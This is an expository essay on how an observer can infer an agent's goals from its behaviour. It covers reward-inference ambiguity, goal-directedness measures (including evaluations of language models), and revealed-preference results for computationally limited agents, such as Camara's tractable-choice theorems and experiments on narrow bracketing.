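Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this part of the argument. He suggested that if a planner and a reward function produce people's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain both. Even the absurd pairs would then contain the sensible one, because they have to include the policy π. Armstrong replied that a sensible pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. Unless a short program can derive all that from the policy, the sensible pair must contain extra information. This reply is reasonable but does not show that no such program exists, so the conjecture remains open. Even if Kokotajlo is right, his suggestion doesn't help with the reversed pair, which contains the same planner and reward with two extra symbols.

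Kokotajlo also argued that if simplicity can't choose between a pair and its reverse, it should be equally useless in physics, where one could reverse the parts of a theory so that the changes cancel. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens and what would happen in other circumstances, and a person's policy already gives those predictions. Dividing the policy into preferences and errors is a further step, which he regards as a way of treating the person rather than a fact about the world.

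Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent so simple that we know its whole program. It presses one button repeatedly until someone outside flips a switch, then presses another button until they flip the switch again. The same program is consistent with three interpretations. The agent might value pressing the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It might value pressing the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys pressing.

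Readers of Armstrong's post suggested extra assumptions that might rule out the absurd pairs. One proposed requiring a simple reward function and a fast planner that does much better than chance at getting reward, but added that this might pick out means instead of ends. Another gave the example of someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich. Assuming that the person preferred this to stabbing themselves rules out many reward functions. Armstrong accepted that such assumptions help, but thought that too many wrong answers would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter asked why a reasonable number of examples shouldn't be enough, and they did not settle the question.

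Kosoy's measure rules out the reversed goal. An agent that plays to win does about as badly as possible at losing, so almost any policy, including very simple ones, would do at least as well. The agent therefore can't score highly for the reversed goal. This result depends on the assumption that an agent is good at achieving its goals, which is one of the assumptions Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer has to supply, and which leads to the wrong answer about the wasp.

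### Agents that act at random

An agent that often acts at random seems to be an easy example of a simple agent with a complex goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, imagines an agent that takes a substantial share of its actions at random. Any simple utility function will eventually conflict with one of those actions, so a function that fits everything the agent has done must be very complex. The function has to become more complex the longer the agent runs, but the agent stays simple.

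This argument is about the record of what the agent did, which is different from the agent's policy. The policy "toss a coin and go left on heads" takes very few bits to describe, but a record of a thousand tosses almost always takes about a thousand. A utility function that assigns 1 to the recorded sequence of turns and 0 to every other sequence also takes about a thousand bits, and its prediction of the next turn has an even chance of being wrong.

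The simplest utility function an observer can ascribe to the policy gives every history the same value. Any policy maximises this function, so it fits the agent but can't be used to predict what the agent will do. More generally, a policy that randomises between two actions can maximise expected utility only if both are equally good. This is why McGregor and colleagues find that no goal makes a random policy uniquely optimal, at least for an agent with unlimited memory.

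Suppose an agent turns left nine times in ten and right otherwise, at random. Each choice carries 0.469 bits on average, so a record of a thousand choices takes about 469 bits. An observer could put all 469 bits into a utility function that ranks right above left exactly where the agent turned right. The observer could instead say that the agent wants to go left but slips one time in ten, and list the slips separately, which also takes about 469 bits. Both descriptions fit the past choices and have similar lengths, but the second predicts the agent's next turn correctly nine times in ten, while the first gives no reason to expect either turn.

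One reader replied to Ngo that real programs usually get their random numbers from a short deterministic procedure. The policy is then deterministic, and a utility function that rewards following it is also short. Another reader suggested labelling each random action as random, so that a simple utility function could count the labels. Ngo answered that an observer would then need labels for every procedure an agent might use, and that it would be better to describe the procedures directly. Ngo's answer seems right, because a utility function that rewards an agent for following its own program only restates the program.

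Acting at random can also serve a simple goal. An agent that wants to win as often as possible at rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent does best by choosing at random. Ngo thinks such situations are rare, but McGregor and colleagues mention another that arises from limited memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability 1/2 at each exit, he takes the second with probability 1/4, which is the best he can do. An observer who ignored his poor memory might think he had no goal, or an extremely complex one.

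### Agents and devices

An observer can also compare an explanation that uses a goal with one that doesn't. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do this with Bayes' rule in *Agents and Devices*. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a utility function, with occasional errors. The observer first gives each possibility a probability of one half, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each.

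They think a falling stone is better described as a device, since someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent with the goal of winning at Go than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

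They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The devices responded only to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allowed about 10^14 deterministic rules. The table gives the description length of each path, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a lower number means a better description.

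| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is almost a thousand times more likely to be an agent than a device. The one that takes a long detour also counts as an agent, so the method can identify a goal even when the agent pursues it badly. The triangle that changes balloons counts as goal-directed only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scored 92.1 (lower is better), and the device explanation was better.

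The random path gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but this means little because neither explanation is any better than a list of the moves. Listing a hundred choices among four moves takes 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6 nats.

These results depend on which explanations the observer considered. "Keep going in circles" was not among the four goals, and if it had been, the circling triangle might have looked like an agent. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that allows every computable device and gives less weight to devices with longer programs. In that version, calling something an agent has a limited advantage, because a device's program can itself contain a planner and a goal, and the planner adds only a fixed length. Kosoy faced the same difficulty. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising computing time, but if the penalty applies to devices and not to agents'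 planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function.

### How well does the goal predict?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a given goal than by guessing at random. For each possible level of success at that goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They then choose the policy that best predicts what the agent does. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the average gain over random guessing in the log probability assigned to the agent's actions, summed over all its decisions.

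In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and one direction leads to cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing with equal odds gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options.

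"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also tests MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a goal square worth 10, cliff squares worth −10 and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The MEG score fell towards zero as the agent's policy became more random. Enlarging the goal from one square to four made the task easier and lowered the score for the true goal, because success was less surprising. But the score stayed high when it was calculated for whichever utility function best predicted the agent. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its path better than the function it was maximising. The utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour may therefore not be the one it is maximising, even when the agent acts perfectly.

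It is much easier to ascribe a complex goal to an agent under MEG than under Kosoy's measure. The agent that always goes left gets the maximum score, 10 × ln 2 or about 6.9, for each of the 8,180-bit functions, because "always left" is the only best policy for each. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal can be about the agent's own actions. They avoid this problem by using goals about other things, such as the agent's position, and mention a penalty for complexity as an alternative.

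Restricting what goals can be about may not be enough. If every left turn switches on a green lamp and every right turn a red one, the same 8,180-bit functions can be defined over the lamps, and the agent still gets the maximum score. Some penalty for complexity seems necessary, and it would rule out the functions Benthall had in mind first.

MEG also gives the same score to the worst possible policy by some standard as to the best. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable for a measure of how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign would separate the two cases. In effect, they leave open which member of Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed pair is correct.

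Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to come from each of two sources, rather than searching for a goal. The sources might be, for example, choosing a policy at random, and choosing a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. They are especially interested in sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, because an agent usually has to plan ahead to get those rewards. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell optimised policies from random ones. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies tended to avoid.

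Another experiment used the language model LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from one random token in each sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even when the models were fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between them. This shows that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because learning from one token in a sequence is only loosely similar to pursuing a distant reward.

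Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples concern agents that can't affect the result. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, moving randomly gets it there as well as any other behaviour would. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it can't influence. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then the highest score as well as the lowest, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

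They also argue that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead to the same run. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe their probabilities as subjective. But once an observer has fixed a set of possible goals and a penalty for complexity, which goal scores best is no longer subjective.

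More recently, researchers have tried to separate what an agent wants from what it can do. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues give a language model a task, such as building a tower of blocks, and separately estimate how good it is at each skill the task requires, such as measuring the blocks. They compare its performance with the best it could achieve by using those skills fully. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that measures badly can therefore build a poor tower and still score 1. This solves the problem of the losing chess player, but only because Everitt and colleagues chose the goal themselves and put it in the instructions.

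*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of the model's internal activity. The behavioural tests change the environment in controlled ways and include tasks with more than one goal. Such changes can distinguish between goals that fit the original behaviour equally well. For instance, if the mouse runs as eagerly to bread as to cheese, it probably wasn't after cheese in particular.

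## What do the choices of a computationally limited agent reveal about its goals?

Most of these tests attribute a goal to an agent only if it pursues that goal well. But a goal can be easy to state and still too hard to pursue well. A bounded agent with such a goal may make choices that suggest a different goal, or none. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what we can learn from such agents' choices.

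### Simon's limits and Friedman's billiard player

In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economic theory required people to know all their options, foresee the consequences and rank them. He argued that real people lack both the information and the computing power to do this. He proposed that they instead decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He later called this "satisficing".

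Suppose a woman takes the first flat she sees that has a balcony and costs less than £900 a month. If the website always lists flats alphabetically by street, her choices maximise a utility function that ranks the acceptable flats in that order. An observer might conclude that she prefers Acacia Avenue to Birch Street, though she has no view about either. If the website shuffled the listings, she would take different flats from the same set on different days, and the observer could tell that she treats all the acceptable ones as equally good.

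Milton Friedman answered objections like Simon's in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). He pointed out that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the paths of the balls. A theory that assumes he solves them predicts his shots well, even though he doesn't. Friedman thought economists should likewise use predictions to judge the assumption that people maximise. He added that firms that don't come close to maximising profits tend to go out of business, so the survivors behave as if they had done the calculations.

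Practice can replace calculation in billiards because the player sees where the ball goes after every shot, and similar shots keep coming up. But practice and competition are also ways of searching for good behaviour, and they take time. If no efficient method exists for some kind of problem, neither years of practice nor competition between firms will produce someone who can solve every new case quickly. So Friedman's answer works only where maximising is not too hard.

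### An easy goal for every shopping record

Consumer theory assumes that a shopper buys the best bundle of goods she can afford. For some utility functions, finding that bundle is intractable. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that if any utility function rationalises a finite record of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. As they put it in *Complexity and economics* (2011), that function is easy to maximise "in every budget set", including budgets the shopper has never faced. The shopper's computational limits therefore rule out no finite record of purchases that consumer theory allows.

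The reason is easiest to see with goods that a shopper can buy in any amount. Suppose rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and a shopper spends 4 on two kilos of rice and one of beans. The next day the prices are the other way round, and she spends 4 on one kilo of rice and two of beans. Let r and b be the amounts of rice and beans, and let

U(r, b) = the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b.

On the first day, a bundle costs r + 2b, so no bundle she can afford scores more than 4. Hers scores 4, because r + 2b = 4 and 2r + b = 5. The same reasoning works for the second day with the two expressions swapped, so U rationalises both purchases.

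In the 1960s, the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to do this for any finite record that is rationalisable at all. His function has one linear expression for each shopping trip, based on that day's prices, and a bundle's utility is the smallest of their values. Finding the best affordable bundle is then a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. For example, if rice and beans both cost 1 a kilo and the shopper has 3 to spend, the function above predicts that she will buy one and a half kilos of each. The proof needs more work when goods come only in whole units, because linear programmes restricted to whole numbers are hard in general.

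So nobody can show from a finite shopping record that a consumer has a goal too hard for her to maximise. But the easier goal that Afriat's method constructs can grow with the record, and after a thousand shopping trips his function may contain a thousand expressions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, point out that functions constructed this way are as long as the records they come from, and so tend to overfit them. Such a function also fails Dennett's test for a real pattern, because it is no shorter than the record.

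They also argue that the easy function must sometimes fail to predict later choices. Suppose a shopper really maximises an intractable utility function. If the easy function correctly predicted all her later purchases, anyone could use it to maximise the intractable function efficiently, which is impossible by assumption.

This argument is sound, but it has two limits. A function can be intractable because of a few rare cases, and an easy function might then predict the shopper's choices correctly nearly all the time. The shopper in the example also can't be a bounded agent. If she always found the best bundle in a reasonable time, her way of choosing would be an efficient method for maximising the function, and an intractable function has no such method. The argument therefore applies only to an agent without ordinary computational limits, and doesn't show that an ordinary shopper has a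 goal that the easy function fails to capture.

Predicting later choices is difficult even with unlimited computing time. Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of observations guarantees accurate predictions if a shopper might have any utility function that increases with the amount of each good, so an observer has to assume something about the function. If it is linear, meaning that each kilo of a good is always worth the same, the observer only needs to learn the goods' relative values. When the shopper buys a larger share of the available rice than of the available beans, the ratio of rice's value to beans' value must be at least the ratio of their prices. Each purchase can narrow the range of possible ratios. With n goods, about n² ln(n²/δ)/δ observations, up to a constant factor, are enough to predict later purchases with an error rate of δ. For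 ten goods and an error rate of 10%, that comes to about 7,000.

If a preference ordering fits someone's past choices, it also determines what they could choose from any new set of options. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) show that some theories of bounded rationality lack this property. Such a theory can fit every observed choice even though no possible set of remaining choices would be consistent with it. An observer who ascribes both a goal and a limited method of choosing therefore has to check that the agent could also make the remaining choices by that method.

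### Rules for choosing from any menu

We can learn little about an agent's computational limits from a finite record of its choices, because the agent might have memorised the right answers. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Modibo Camara (2021) therefore considers what an agent would choose from every menu it might face. In Camara's model, the agent makes many decisions at once, and each option is a lottery, meaning that its payment depends on how things turn out. For instance, an investor might choose either a share or a bond from each of thirty companies. The menu lists only sixty options, but the investor can combine them into 2^30 portfolios, or about a billion.

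An agent is rational in Camara's sense if it maximises the expected value of a single continuous utility function on every menu. The menus include every pair of lotteries, so its choices determine that function, apart from its zero point and unit.

An agent's choices are tractable if some algorithm could make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. This is a weak requirement, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps on a description of length n meets it but would be useless in practice. How hard it is to choose also depends on how the menu is described. If a holding company says that its profits will be high provided a puzzle about delivery routes has a solution, investors may have to solve the puzzle before they can choose well. Camara avoids this problem by assuming that menus simply list what each option pays in each case.

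A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of parts that each depend on one decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An investor with such a function can compare the share and the bond in each company without thinking about the others. That takes sixty evaluations instead of a billion. Economists call making decisions separately like this "narrow choice bracketing".

Camara's Theorem 1 applies to agents whose choices are symmetric, meaning that they don't care which decision a payment comes from. If such an agent is rational and tractable, and P ≠ NP, its utility function must be additively separable. P ≠ NP is the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

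Suppose a host has to answer thirty yes-or-no questions about a party, such as whether to serve wine and whether to play music. Each guest has two wishes about the answers and will be happy if either is granted. Finding the answers that please the most guests is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of it if P ≠ NP. Now suppose one guest is picked at random, and each answer is a lottery that pays 1 if it grants one of that guest's wishes and 0 otherwise. An agent whose utility is the largest of the thirty payments gets 1 if the guest is happy and 0 if not, so its expected utility is the proportion of guests who are happy. An agent that could always maximise this utility could also, for every party, find the answers that please the most guests.

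Camara proves that some translation of this kind works for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable. Under the quadratic function (x₁ + x₂ + …)², for example, a guest with two granted wishes would count four times as much as a guest with one. Camara therefore splits each guest's case into three and adjusts the payments so that every happy guest counts the same.

### The investor who cares about total income

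Suppose an investor cares only about her total income, so her utility is f(x₁ + x₂ + …) for some function f. This is symmetric, because a pound from one company is as good as a pound from another. Theorem 1 then requires it to be additively separable, and with two payments that can each be 0 or 1, that means

f(0) + f(2) = f(1) + f(1).

The second pound must add as much utility as the first. The same must hold for other amounts, so f must be a straight line, and the investor must be indifferent to risk. A square-root function, which describes an investor who dislikes risk, fails the test because √0 + √2 is about 1.41 and √1 + √1 is 2.

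Such an investor can't consider her assets one at a time. Suppose she has two assets and can choose whether each pays her 1 if a coin lands heads or 1 if the same coin lands tails. If she picks heads for both, she gets 2 or nothing, and her expected utility is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If she picks heads for one and tails for the other, she gets 1 for certain, which has a utility of 1. She can't find the better combination by considering each asset alone, because heads and tails then look equally good. With hundreds of assets whose payments are connected in complicated ways, no efficient method finds the best combination every time.

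Camara therefore concludes that an investor who cares about total income is either risk-neutral or fails to maximise expected utility. Most investors seem to dislike risk, so the second looks more likely. Camara allows that maximising may be tractable if the investor only faces a restricted class of menus, but thinks economists should then check that it is.

This result concerns much simpler goals than the ones Benthall had in mind. A very short program can compute the square root of total income, and an agent can evaluate it almost instantly for any outcome. This utility function would count as a desire even under the strict rule that the agent must be able to derive utilities quickly from what it stores, but the agent still can't always find the option that maximises it.

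### When some decisions depend on others

Without symmetry, a rational and tractable agent has a little more freedom. Suppose someone is choosing a city to live in and which snow boots, swimsuits and other products to buy. How much she values each product depends on the city but not on the other products, so she can find the best version of each product for each city and then compare the cities. Camara calls this "dynamic choice bracketing". With five cities and four versions of each of 100 products, it takes 2,000 evaluations, whereas there are about 8 × 10^60 possible combinations.

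Camara uses a graph to define how much decisions can depend on each other before maximising becomes intractable. The graph has a point for each decision, and a line joins two points if the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. In the example, lines join the city to every product, but no two products are joined. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting points and merging pairs of joined points. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the example it never exceeds 2, however many products there are. If every decision affects the value of every other, it equals the number of decisions.

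Theorem 2 states that, if the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis holds, a rational and tractable agent must have a Hadwiger separable utility function. This also applies to agents that get a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the menu's description but not on the menu itself. The hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is that solving certain logic puzzles takes exponential time even with such hints. Theorem 3 is a partial converse that needs no conjecture. If a utility function is Hadwiger separable and quick to compute, an agent with suitable hints can maximise expected utility in polynomial time, as long as each decision leaves the options for the others unchanged.

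For symmetric functions, Hadwiger separability is the same as additive separability. If one pair of decisions interacts, then by symmetry every pair does, and the Hadwiger number is as large as possible.

### Do the two results conflict?

Echenique and colleagues found that computational limits have no observable consequences for consumers, while Camara found that they have drastic consequences for choices under risk. Camara points out that the first result is about a finite record of purchases and the second is about a rule for choosing from every possible menu. An algorithm can store the best choice from each menu on any finite list and choose in some other way from all other menus.

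Part of the earlier result still holds in Camara's setting. If the agent need not be symmetric, no finite record of its choices can show that its goal is too hard to maximise. This is because Hadwiger separability only restricts a utility function's behaviour as the number of decisions grows without bound. An observer who has seen an agent make fifty kinds of decision can suppose that those fifty all affect each other and that no others do. The Hadwiger number then never exceeds fifty, so the supposed utility function is Hadwiger separable.

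For a symmetric agent, who treats all her income alike, a single choice can show that no utility function fits all the choices she would make. An additively separable utility function gives the investor's two portfolios, heads with heads and heads with tails, exactly the same expected utility. If she strictly prefers the second, which is a safe hedge, her utility function is not additively separable. Assuming P ≠ NP and that her choices can be computed efficiently, either she doesn't treat the two assets alike or she doesn't maximise expected utility on every menu.

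### Serving a goal well without appearing to have one

An agent that can't maximise its utility function might still want to do reasonably well by it. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that doing so can conflict with being rational. Suppose an agent has an objective, such as the square root of its total income, and wants to guarantee at least a fixed share of the best possible result on every menu. For many objectives, if a tractable rule maximises the expected value of some utility function, the share it can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows. But there is a tractable rule that guarantees at least half, and it doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function. The theorem relies on the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are intractable even with hints of polynomial length. This is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the conjecture behind Theorem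 2.

The proof uses a menu on which making each decision separately gives a poor overall result. Suppose an investor chooses between two bonds from each of 100 companies, and 102 scenarios are equally likely. Each company's "own" bond pays 1 in a single scenario, which is different for each company. The "common" bonds all pay 1 in each of the last two scenarios. Within each company, the common bond is the better choice on its own because it is twice as likely to pay. But an investor who buys all 100 common bonds gets 100 in two scenarios and nothing in the rest. If her utility is the square root of her total payoff, her expected utility is 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20. With 100 own bonds, she would get 1 in all but two scenarios, for an expected utility of about 0.98.

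A greedy investor does better still, and no portfolio on this menu is better than hers. She goes through the companies in order and picks the bond that adds most to her expected utility given what she already has, as if the remaining companies would pay nothing. She buys the common bond from the first company. For the second company, another common bond would raise her income from 1 to 2 in two scenarios, adding 2 × (√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102. An own bond would add 1/102, so she buys that, and she does the same for every remaining company.

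| Number of companies | Expected utility, choosing separately | Expected utility, choosing greedily | Share of the best result from choosing separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 2% |

A cleverer investor with a different utility function would face the same problem. If she is rational and tractable, her utility function is Hadwiger separable, by Theorem 2. Camara proves that any such function is additively separable over a large group of the decisions, and one can build a menu like this one from that group. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best result for any objective that never falls as payments rise, has diminishing returns and is quick to compute. It often does much better, as it does here.

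The greedy investor's choices don't maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. She gives the earlier companies absolute priority, so a tiny improvement for the first outweighs any improvement for the second. This violates the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. That violation is a technicality, but other good methods depart further from the theory, which makes it harder for an observer to ascribe a utility function. For example, an agent could compare the greedy method's choice with that of some rational, tractable rule and take whichever is better by its objective. It would never do worse than the rational rule and would always get at least half of the best result. But which of two portfolios it picked could depend on which others were available, so no fixed ranking of portfolios would fit its choices. Camara also describes a method that sometimes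 chooses at random. If the objective is the largest single payment, this method guarantees about 63% of the best result on average.

The theorem describes something like the reverse of Benthall's bodhisattva, who acts as if it had a goal that it doesn't represent. The greedy investor represents her goal and consults it at every step, so it is a desire in Benthall's sense. But an observer would not find a utility function whose expected value she always maximises, apart from one over whole histories that simply rewards her for following her own policy. The observer would learn nothing new from that function.

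An observer who accepts approximate maximising can do much better. The description "she wants a high square root of total income and chooses greedily" is short and predicts everything the investor does. However, Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that a different planner with the opposite goal would fit her choices equally well. If she maximised exactly, the observer could recover her utility function from her choices between pairs of lotteries, but since she doesn't, the observer has to know or guess how she chooses.

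Camara draws a stronger conclusion, that it is generally unclear why a limited agent should have revealed preferences at all. The agent cares about doing well by its real objective, if it has one, rather than about making sense to an onlooker. This seems right about what the agent should care about, but it leaves open how far a typical agent's choices depart from a maximiser's. Theorem 4 doesn't settle that because it concerns the worst menu, and an investor who chooses separately may do well on most menus.

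In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary, Camara replies to a similar objection about worst cases. A method might take a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if no answer came, settle for something worse. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that it isn't rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The objection is therefore to the definition of rationality, not to the definition of tractability. This is a good defence of the theorems, but a utility function that accounts for 99% of an agent's choices is still a great success for someone trying to work out what the agent wants.

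Another objection is that people are not Turing machines, the idealised computers in Camara's proofs. Camara answers that the theorems hold as long as people can't efficiently solve problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard. If someone could make the choices that the theorems rule out, we could use those choices to solve such problems, which would be a more remarkable discovery than the paper's own results.

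Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*. Camara presented the same main results in a talk in November 2024.

### How people choose

People do make decisions separately when they would gain by combining them. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1981, 150 participants chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of participants, and only 3% chose the opposite pair. Combined, the popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases.

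Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in "Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices" (2009), and 28% of participants still chose a pair that was worse whatever happened. From these results and a large survey, they estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly.

A bad pair of choices shows that someone failed to fully combine two decisions, but they may still have combined them in part. In "Revealing Choice Bracketing" (2024), Andrew Ellis and David Freeman tested whether people make decisions separately (narrow bracketing), together (broad bracketing) or somewhere in between. Their participants divided money between risky assets, divided money between other people, and shopped for goods whose combined value the experimenters had fixed. Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0% to 16% with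 broad bracketing. After adjusting for how easily each theory could be satisfied by chance, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13% and something in between 6%.

These results fit Camara's prediction but are weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had only four combinations to compare, so intractability can't have stopped them from finding the best one. They may have been applying a habit that makes sense for someone who faces thousands of decisions, or they may not have thought of adding the amounts together. Either way, goals inferred from choices like these can be wrong. In the utility function that best fits a narrow bracketer, a dollar from one decision is different from a dollar from another, even if the person would say that all dollars are the same to them.

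In "Uncertainty and Computational Complexity" (2019), Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski argue that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable in most situations, and they discuss experiments in which people tried to solve computationally hard problems. One of these is the knapsack problem, in which a person has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts found in 2016 that people did worse on the versions that are harder for computers. Only a minority found the best set, and those who did seemed not to realise it. Participants also kept working long after more effort had stopped helping.

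Suppose a bag can hold 10 kilos, and someone can fill it from a 6-kilo lamp worth £30 and two 5-kilo clocks worth £24 each. The lamp has the highest value and the highest value per kilo, so a person who starts with the best item takes the lamp and has no room for a clock, even though the two clocks together are worth £48. An observer who assumed that the person was maximising would wrongly conclude that they valued the lamp more than both clocks. In a knapsack experiment, the experimenters can recognise this error because they set the values themselves. Outside the laboratory, the observer would have to find out how the person chose before inferring what the person wanted.

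## Can a simple agent pursue a complex goal that it does not represent?

Benthall's bodhisattva acts as if it had a goal too complex for it to represent, so the extra complexity must come from outside it. Herbert Simon described one possible source in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He imagined an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant goes around pebbles and avoids steep slopes, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon thought that the ant was simple, and that its path looked complicated because the beach was complicated.

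### What the environment adds

Suppose the ant meets a thousand ridges on its way home and passes each on the lower side. If the ridges are random, recording its path takes about a thousand bits, one for each ridge. The rule "head for the nest and pass each ridge on its lower side" is much shorter, and its length would stay the same if the beach had a million ridges.

Let π be the agent's policy and μ the environment, a rule that gives what happens next after each history. If neither involves chance, a program that contains both can run them together and print everything that happens. So

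K(outcome) ≤ K(π) + K(μ) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions for running them together. If chance plays a part, the program must also list the results of the chance events.

A utility function that gives 1 to this outcome and 0 to all others is about as long as the description of the outcome. A function that rewards an agent for its own actions needs to be only slightly longer than the agent's policy, but one that rewards the results of those actions can be longer by as much as K(μ), the complexity of the environment. A real beach might take millions of bits to describe, so a simple agent can maximise a utility function far more complex than itself.

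We still have to decide whether to ascribe that function to the agent. An observer who knew nothing about the beach might say that the ant wanted to trace exactly that path, while one who could see the ridges would say that it wanted to get home. They could settle the question by raking the beach and letting the ant try again. If it got home by a different path, it was not trying to trace the first one. Kosoy's measure would also favour the second observer's explanation, because it penalises complex goals.

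### Catching a ball

Psychologists have studied a similar case in ball games. A fielder has to reach the place where a ball comes down. Calculating that place would take some difficult physics and a lot of information, including the ball's speed and spin and the wind. Gerd Gigerenzer describes a simpler method that he calls the "gaze heuristic". Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it and runs so that the angle of gaze stays the same. This keeps the ratio of the ball's height to its horizontal distance from the fielder constant, so that distance shrinks to zero as the ball comes down.

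The physicist Seville Chapman proposed a more general version in 1968. Let α be the angle between the fielder's line of sight to the ball and the horizontal. Chapman's rule is to run so that tan α increases at a constant rate. Suppose a ball lands 60 metres away after four seconds, with no air resistance and gravity of 10 metres per second squared. The table gives tan α for three fielders who stand still.

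| Time | Height of ball | Standing at 50 m | Standing at 60 m | Standing at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder in the right place, tan α rises at a constant rate of one third per second. The rise speeds up for a fielder who is too close and should run back, and slows down for one who is too far away and should run forward.

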